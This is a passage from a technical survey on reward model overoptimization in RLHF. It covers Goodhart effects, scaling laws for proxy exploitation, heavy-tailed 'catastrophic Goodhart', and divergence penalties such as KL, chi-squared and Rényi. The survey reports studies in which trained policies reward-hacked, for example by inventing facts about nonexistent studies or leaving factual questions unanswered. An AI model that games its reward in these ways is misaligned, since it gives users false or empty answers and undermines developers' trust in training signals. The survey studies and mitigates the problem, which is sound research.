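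The true reward falls only because the proxy scores the exploit higher than the good output. If the proxy gave both a score of 1, the exploit would remain 999 times rarer than the good output at every $\beta$, and the true reward would keep rising.

In the same taxonomy, this is extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation, in which a policy learned to score well on the proxy reward by leaving cars standing indefinitely on highway on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do this, so the proxy's correlation with the true reward under ordinary driving did not reveal the problem.

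To produce the effect deliberately, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and defined the true reward to equal the proxy, except among the top-scoring few percent, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. The true reward of best-of-$n$ rose and then collapsed as $n$ grew.

They also state an overly general theorem, that the curve has at most one turning point whenever the true reward depends only on the proxy score. If we add to the example a fourth output with probability $10^{-12}$, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 1, the numbers in the table barely change, but the true reward then climbs from −0.85 at $\beta = 0.2$ to 0.99 at $\beta = 0.125$. A single peak is guaranteed if the average true reward, as a function of the proxy score, rises to one peak and then falls.

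### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard so that they could track the true reward through many runs. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO, and recorded the gold score.

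One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and it had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Results for individual questions are erratic, but averages over many questions gave smooth curves.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and with $a$ and $b$ for the fitted coefficients, the curves for the gain in gold score are

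$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. The second peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times as many nats as at its peak, so it declines more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

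The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For RL, a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, and the improvement came entirely from a smaller $b$. More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same data did not.

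A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. But both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. Only two sizes were tested, which makes this a weak basis for predictions about much larger policies.

PPO's gold score rose and fell at larger KL divergences than best-of-n's. At the same proxy score, PPO's gold score was at first lower than best-of-n's, but it later reached a higher peak.

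These PPO runs had no KL penalty, so their target was not a tilted distribution. The covariance formula is still relevant because an idealized form of plain reward maximization passes through the same tilted distributions. Suppose each small training step changes the log-probability of every response in proportion to its score minus the current average. After training time $t$, the policy is the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{tr}$ and renormalized, so $t$ replaces $1/\beta$. For Gaussian rewards, its divergence from the reference is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, which agrees with the roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues saw. PPO only approximates these steps, and its extra divergence shows that its policies deviate from the tilted distributions.

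Gao and colleagues also used their RL curve to estimate the value of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during training. If $k$ proxies each guide an equal share of the distance $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score increases by $b\,d\log k$, so each additional proxy adds less than the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimization but helped less with each round.

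### A plateau instead of a fall

The true reward doesn't always fall during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies with RL and a KL penalty, pairing each with two proxies of matched accuracy. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models. At the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score. Yet the gold score mostly leveled off and never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In terms of the formula, the regression slope fell to about zero and stayed there.

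Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. The drop was 0.067 standard deviations in a run with a weaker penalty and at most 0.007 in two runs with stronger penalties. But each of these settings was run only once, and some runs at the main setting dropped as much as the weaker-penalty run.

Their probes of particular behaviors are more informative because they compare what a proxy rewards with what training increases. One proxy, built on a Qwen model, scored invented details above honest statements of uncertainty. Policies trained against it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other, built on a Llama model, gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

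Both proxies scored answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about the same as other answers, although their gold scores were far lower. Training barely changed how often such answers appeared. The covariance formula predicts this for any behavior uncorrelated with the proxy, no matter how harmful it is.

### The same shape without a reward model

DPO and similar methods train directly on preference pairs, so they have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods still overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

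The win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs with small $\beta$ did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models reached the largest divergences and got worse almost immediately. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a quadratic one that is smallest at a fixed margin between the two responses. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline.

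Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the RL curve, so we can't choose between the two formulas from these data.

Each DPO policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. But the implicit reward differs for every $\beta$ and every checkpoint, so the policies don't lie on one tilted path, and the covariance formula doesn't explain why true reward rises and then falls. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which constrains the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with opposite winners. The loss depends only on the odds between these two responses, so a policy that gives the third response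 98% of the probability can have the same loss as one that gives it none.

To test whether training moves probability to unseen responses, they trained small recurrent networks on a toy problem with one preference pair. All three methods put substantial probability on sequences that were not in the data. Among summarization models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relation to win rate, so a developer can't detect the decline by monitoring how well the model fits its training preferences.

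### How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on KL divergence, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward. Their bound on the gain in true reward is

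$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

In the model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with mean $\mu$, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The parameter $p$ roughly measures how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

The part with $K$ is the square-root law. For the other part, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. No policy can then do better than to find the best suitable response among those compared. Let $Z$ be the gain from that response, or zero if none of them beats the mean. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for every $t > 0$

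$$\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most $\log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is the expression from the proof of the square-root law, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of the KL divergence. Minimizing it over $t$ gives the bound. If $p = 0.01$, the data limit the gain to $2.3\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000.

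When $K$ and $M$ are large, comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives a gain within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound. The growth rate is the same with noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score over all $n$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

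The peak clearly grows very slowly with the amount of data. It is less certain that it grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, because a straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation. The two are hard to distinguish because $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square root is nearly straight over that range. Statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better.

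The results changed little when best-of-n was replaced with tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. They also held, with a somewhat looser fit, when noise reversed a third of the training labels. Neither test trained a policy, so these tests don't show whether RL would reach the same peaks.

The bound does not predict a fall in true reward. Its proof that the limit is attainable uses the ideal proxy, which scores each response by its average true reward given the data. With that proxy, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward for every policy, so stronger optimization can't lower the true reward. Once $K$ exceeds the limit set by the data, the bound stays flat. A fall can only come from a proxy that extrapolates badly from its data, and the theory leaves out such proxies.

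### What theory accounts for in the curves

The start of the curve follows from the control view without assumptions about the reward error. For small $\eta$, the true reward increases by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)$ and the divergence is about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$, with the covariance and variance taken under the reference model. The increase is therefore about $\rho\,\sigma_g\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for any distribution with finite exponential averages, so a graph against $d$ starts as a straight line. The turning-point condition and the limit at very small $\beta$, where only the top-scoring outputs remain, are equally general.

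Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula needs an assumption about the error. Suppose that proxy scores under the reference model are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the average quality at score $s$ is $a's - b's^2$ plus a constant. Tilting moves the mean score to $\eta$, so the true gain is $a'\eta - b'\eta^2$. Since $\eta = \sqrt2\,d$, this equals

$$\sqrt2\,a'd - 2b'd^2,$$

which has exactly the form $d(a - bd)$. Best-of-n stays close to the tilted path, so the success of the formula is understandable if quality bends downward smoothly as the score increases. Gao and colleagues offer a similar reading. They attribute the shortfall in $a$, compared with the slope of the proxy score, to regressional Goodhart, and most of $b$ to extremal Goodhart. The control problem itself gives no reason for the quadratic.

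The RL formula is an empirical fit. Its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite, but if the tails of the true reward are no heavier than a Gaussian's, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt2\,d$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the origin, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. The trends with proxy size are also empirical. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law has a derivation, but it assumes independent Gaussian true rewards, whereas the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined for four prompts were all skewed toward low values.

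The position of the peak depends on the quality of outputs that the reference model rarely produces, and these may be missing from samples of that model. In the three-output example, a sample of 8,192 outputs has a 44% chance of containing no exploit, and reweighting such a sample would give an estimate of true reward that never falls.

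## When a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors

Rare outputs can also make the exact solution undefined. The tilted distribution divides by the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and a tiny share of very high scores can make that average infinite. The KL penalty then no longer limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain.

### When the average is infinite

The tilted distribution exists only if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model is finite, where $r$ is the reward. For Gaussian rewards, this average is finite at every $\beta > 0$. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that an output of the reference model has reward above $t$. If $p(t) = e^{-t/s}$, the average is finite only for $\beta > s$. As $\beta$ falls toward $s$, the expected reward under the tilted distribution grows without limit, and at $\beta = s$ the distribution no longer exists. A reward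 distribution is heavy-tailed if $p(t)$ eventually exceeds every decaying exponential $e^{-ct}$, however small $c > 0$ is. For such rewards the average is infinite at every $\beta$, so the tilted distribution does not exist however strong the KL penalty is.

A rough calculation explains the three cases. Suppose a policy gives a small fixed probability $a$ to outputs that score above $t$. For large $t$, this adds at least about $at$ to the expected reward and about $a\log(1/p(t))$ nats to the divergence, so the move is worthwhile if

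$$t > \beta\log\frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

For Gaussian rewards, the right-hand side grows like $t^2$ and eventually exceeds the left-hand side. For exponential tails, both sides grow in proportion to $t$, so which side is larger depends on how $\beta$ compares with $s$. For heavy tails, the right-hand side grows more slowly than $t$, so a high enough $t$ satisfies the condition at any $\beta$.

In the control problem, an infinite average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ means that the starting state has infinite desirability. The objective then has no maximum, and the optimal next-token rule divides infinity by infinity. The path-integral estimate does not clearly show this, because an average over finitely many samples is always finite, although it keeps growing with more samples.

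### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to reward errors by writing the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It proves that if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy exceeds any target for the expected proxy reward while staying within any KL limit, however small. The result applies to language models because a policy can reproduce any reweighting of whole responses, as in the exact solution.

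The proof moves a little probability onto the tail. For example, if the proxy reward originally exceeds $t$ with probability $p(t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$, we can raise that probability to $1/\sqrt t$ and leave relative probabilities on each side of $t$ unchanged. For large $t$, this raises the expected proxy reward by at least $\sqrt t$, while the divergence is about $2.5\log t/\sqrt t$ nats, which goes to zero as $t$ grows.

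| Threshold $t$ | New probability above $t$ | Proxy gain, at least | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
| $10^8$ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 0.00007 |

At $t = 10^8$, even $\beta = 1{,}000$ subtracts only 4.5 from a proxy reward gain of 10,000. With Gaussian rewards, the same KL divergence of 0.0045 nats would raise the average reward by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The policy behaves like the reference model in 9,999 outputs out of 10,000, so if true rewards lie between −1 and 1, their average can change by at most 0.0002. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward is huge but the true reward does not improve.

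This failure cannot occur when the proxy reward has light tails. If the average of $e^{cr}$ is finite for some positive $c$, the entropy inequality behind the square-root law bounds the proxy gain at every KL divergence, and the bound shrinks to zero with the divergence. If the error is also independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty improves the true reward. Its expected value approaches the highest possible value as $\beta$ falls, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. Taking $\beta$ to zero requires the average of $e^{cr}$ to be finite for every positive $c$, which excludes exponential tails.

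Independence is a demanding assumption, and an error that merely averages zero at every level of quality is no substitute for it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 for outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Almost all of the highest proxy scores then come from outputs of middling quality, since only those have errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward approaches 1 rather than growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling outputs strict selection still favors those closest to 1.)

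Heavy-tailed reward errors also cause problems without a KL penalty. Suppose we keep only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept outputs falls back to the average over all outputs, because a very high proxy score almost always comes from an extreme error.

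Training may not find the bad policies that the theorem about small KL divergences proves to exist. RL learns from the policy's own samples, and in the example the reference model produces a score above $10^8$ once in $10^{24}$ outputs. Training could reach such scores only through a chain of less extreme outputs, each rewarded more than the last. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would grow together.

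### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked whether real scores are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could be a sign of a heavy tail.

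Samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method for constructing adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward for 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama.

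This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and one set of its experiments used artificially heavy-tailed scores. The falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the cause is dependence between error and true reward, since the features that produce large errors may also make outputs worse.

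### What a bounded score still allows

One response is to bound the reward, but the bound has to apply to each output. If every reward lies between 0 and $R$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is finite and the proxy gain is at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing only the *average* reward makes the problem worse under heavy tails, because a policy can then get nearly the maximum with almost no divergence, and no other policy can do much better.

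But bounding the proxy reward does not bound the harm. Suppose an exploit has probability $10^{-9}$ under the reference model and a proxy reward of 1, while every other output has a proxy reward of 0. At $\beta = 1/\log(10^9) \approx 0.048$, the exploit makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 9.7 nats. The true reward of the exploit can be arbitrarily low. Bounding can also introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if clipping gives both the same reward.

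Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model using PPO, with the raw reward and with different transformations of it. They used another language model to compare each trained model with the model before RL, and corrected for length, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The raw reward gave a win rate of 0.1%. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave 0.0%, possibly because the clipping range rises with the policy's scores. Subtracting the score of a reference response and then applying the sigmoid function gave 70.8%.

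The shape of the bounded reward also mattered. The policy eventually hacked a steeper sigmoid that was shifted to rise late and abruptly, even though this reward also stays between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, so that the policy gains little from reaching the highest scores.

### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so making an output a million times more likely adds only about 14 nats per unit of its new probability. The $\chi^2$ divergence uses the ratio itself:

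$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]-1.$$

For any function $h$ of the output, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(h)}.$$

This requires only a finite variance, which a distribution with a $t^{-3}$ tail has. In the example at $t = 10^8$, the KL divergence is 0.0045 nats but $\chi^2$ is $10^{16}$. A policy with $\chi^2 \le 0.01$ could gain at most 0.09.

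Since $h$ can be the reward error, the inequality also protects the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee from this. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference model and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The proxy is then $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an uncorrelated remainder, and the remainder's average can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Hence

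$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing the proxy reward minus $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma_r$ is the proxy's standard deviation. In the three-output example of the previous section, this coefficient is 0.04. The policy that maximizes this objective produces the good output 98% of the time and the exploit 1.8% of the time, for a true reward of 0.96. The guaranteed gain is 0.80, and the actual gain is 0.86. With a KL penalty, no value of $\beta$ raised the true reward much above 0.45.

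The example is a favorable case for the method because $\rho$ is known and the exploit is very rare. In an RLHF test that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the best $\chi^2$ penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty reached 16.81. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

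For agents in random environments, the guarantee requires a penalty on the divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit. In a simulation of insulin dosing, training with this kind of penalty improved substantially on the starting policy, while penalizing the choice of each action gave no improvement, whether the penalty used KL or $\chi^2$. For single responses from a language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

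*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a related bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The policy's expected proxy and true rewards differ by at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution, where $\chi^2$ measures the policy's departure from that distribution. But $\chi^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, which exceeds 22,000 when the KL divergence from the training distribution is 10 nats. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is then at least about 15, although the two rewards can't differ by more than 1. Guarantees of this type are therefore informative only when the policy is fairly close to the reference.

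### χ² in preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds the $\chi^2$ penalty into DPO. The optimum under a pure $\chi^2$ penalty gives some outputs zero probability, and DPO can't compute a reward from a zero probability, so the paper adds a KL term. The only other changes are to replace the log ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, and to clip extreme values. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy multiplies an output's probability by at most roughly $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL alone. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are about 21 and 500 million.

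In their illustration, the reference model gives a safe response half the time and two others with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For large $n$, there is about a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The fitted reward may then give the worthless one the top score of 1, while correctly giving the safe response 0.5. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL optimum chooses the worthless response 96% of the time and the mixed optimum about 0.5% of the time. No method could learn from these data which rare response is better, but the mixed penalty keeps the policy from concentrating on either.

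The experiment compared the methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass through the data and 0.5% after four, while the new method stayed above 50%, partly because the new method's penalty is stronger at the same $\beta$. The best reported final win rates were 56.5% for the new method and 55.8% for DPO, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. So the new method was much less sensitive to $\beta$ and to overtraining, but it was not clearly better than DPO when both were well tuned.

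### Rényi divergences and the loss of linearity

Rényi divergences connect the two penalties. The divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha-1}\Big],$$

which approaches KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1 and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$. Zhang and colleagues show that when the limit on $D_\alpha$ is binding, the policy with the highest expected reward is

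$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(r(y)-\nu\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero and the threshold $\nu$ makes the policy meet the limit. The weights grow as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. For the $t^{-3}$ tail, orders above 1.5 keep the expected reward finite and orders below 1.5 do not. Zhang and colleagues also prove a finite bound for tails such as $e^{-\sqrt t}$, but it does not shrink to zero with the divergence, so it excludes unlimited inflation and little more. Best-of-n is safe from unlimited inflation too, since it never multiplies an output's probability by more than $n$.

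These penalties lack some of the structure that makes KL control easy. If $\nu$ were known, one could still generate the optimal response token by token, using the reference model's average of the final weights in place of $z$. But $\nu$ depends on the rewards of all possible responses to the prompt, so there is no linear equation to solve from one state to the next, and solutions for different rewards don't add. The $\chi^2$ divergence also doesn't add up over tokens, and it is hard to estimate for long texts because a single sampled response with a log ratio of 20 contributes about 500 million to the average.

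Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, did keep the linearity with a Rényi cost, by changing the objective as well. Instead of the expected cost, the controller minimizes $\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\alpha\cdot\text{cost})]$, which penalizes variable costs if $\alpha$ is positive and favors them if $\alpha$ is negative. The control cost is a Rényi divergence of matching order, with the passive dynamics as its first argument. The two changes offset each other. For $\alpha \ne 1$, the function $z(x) = \exp(-(1-\alpha)v(x))$ satisfies

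$$z(x) = \exp(-(1-\alpha)q(x))\,\mathbb{E}_p[z(x')],$$

and $\alpha = 0$ recovers Todorov's original equation. In a simulation with two hills, the risk-averse controller kept to the lower but broader hill, and the risk-seeking one chose the taller, steeper hill.

For text, this changes how the controller values uncertain continuations. In the earlier example, completions of the first partial response always earn 0.5, while completions of the second earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $\beta = 0.5$, the standard controller multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 1.54. The factor is 1.27 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 for $\alpha = 1$.

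Risk aversion does not protect against reward errors. The optimal controller still multiplies the passive probabilities by $\exp(-v)$, so the last step tilts them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ for any $\alpha$, and a heavy-tailed score causes the same failure. Risk aversion does not correct a consistently wrong score because it only penalizes randomness in the outcome.

### Correcting the reward instead

Unlike a KL penalty, which restrains good and bad changes alike, a better reward removes the incentive for the bad ones. An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In the three-output example, suppose that one of four models gives the exploit a score of 3 and the others correctly give it −1. The average is 0, below the good output's score of 1, so the true reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. If all four models share the flaw, the average is still 3 and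 the ensemble does not help. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles reduce overoptimization but that correlated errors can remain.

The experiments also tested a related method, WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. Its win rate was 60.7%, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary reward model and 70.8% for the sigmoid. Two other corrections, a reward model designed to ignore length and one trained with extra regularization, both ended with win rates of 0.0%.

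Pessimism lowers a score where the evidence for it is weak, for example by taking the lowest score in an ensemble. A low score from one model is then enough to suppress an exploit, but also a good answer which that model undervalues. Huang and colleagues interpret the $\chi^2$ penalty as pessimism without an ensemble. The penalty in effect subtracts an amount proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from an output's reward, and a high ratio marks an output that is rare in data drawn from the reference model.

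*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes a more targeted correction that splits the reward into a clean part and a part that reflects exploitable features. Training can then use the clean part alone, or subtract or cap the exploitable part, while keeping a KL term. This can remove the incentive for a known exploit at any $\beta$, but it does not protect against flaws that the split misses.

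## What the reference model determines

The tilted distribution combines a reward with a reference model. Errors in the reward explain overoptimization, but the reference model matters just as much. It determines how the optimal policy divides probability among outputs with similar rewards, and how much extra reward a rare output needs to become common.

### The log-odds rule

For two responses to the same prompt, dividing one tilted probability by the other cancels the normalizing constant. Taking logarithms leaves

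$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The right-hand side contains only two rewards and two reference probabilities, all easy to compute. So we can calculate exactly how much more likely one output is than another at the optimum, even for a large language model.

An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. A very small reference probability has a similar effect when the reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward can change the log odds between two outputs by at most 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by at most about 22,000. A correct answer that starts out a billion times less likely than some wrong answer is still at least about 45,000 times less likely at the optimum.

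If two outputs have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model, at every $\beta$. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy uses the common method 95.2% of the time and the rare one 4.8% of the time. The ratio is still 20 to 1, and lowering $\beta$ further doesn't change it.

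If the rarer output has the higher reward, by $\Delta R$, it overtakes the more common one when $\beta$ falls below

$$\beta_{\text{cross}} = \frac{\Delta R}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{common}}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rare}})}.$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05 each, and another has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95 each. The formula gives the two groups equal probabilities at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$, and the trained policy did favor the first group at $\beta = 0.15$ and the second at $\beta = 0.10$. The groups' probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only for $\beta$ between about 0.10 and 0.21, and at $\beta =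 0.01$ the second group is about $10^{10}$ times more likely.

### Loss of diversity at the optimum

Many researchers have observed that RL makes a language model's outputs better but more alike. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that this is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. They call a policy multimodal if every high-reward output has a high probability, and they show that under common settings the exact optimum isn't multimodal, so solving the same problem with more computing power or a better algorithm would not make the outputs more varied.

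When rewards differ, a weak KL penalty turns a small difference in reward into an enormous difference in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, an output whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. A learned reward model almost never gives two equally good answers the same score, so noise may determine which one is favored. When rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers to a mathematics problem, the optimum never makes a rare solution more likely relative to a common one.

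Only the first case is a loss. In the second, the optimal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the reference model's mixture of correct ones. The rare method in the example becomes almost five times as common, appearing once in 21 attempts instead of once in 100. If the reference model's correct answers mostly use one method, the policy's will too.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They train one model to slip errors into correct reasoning steps and another to detect them. Both models get a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. They argue that this rules out mode collapse, because if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum.

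Both claims are correct, since they define collapse differently. Juneja and colleagues mean that some outputs have a probability of exactly zero, which can't happen at any positive $\beta$ with finite rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues use the term when good outputs are too rare to matter. A model that gives a good output a probability of $10^{-43}$ has collapsed only in the second sense, because that probability is positive but too small for the output ever to be sampled in practice.

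The entropy bonus does change the picture. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus of strength $\eta$ gives the optimum

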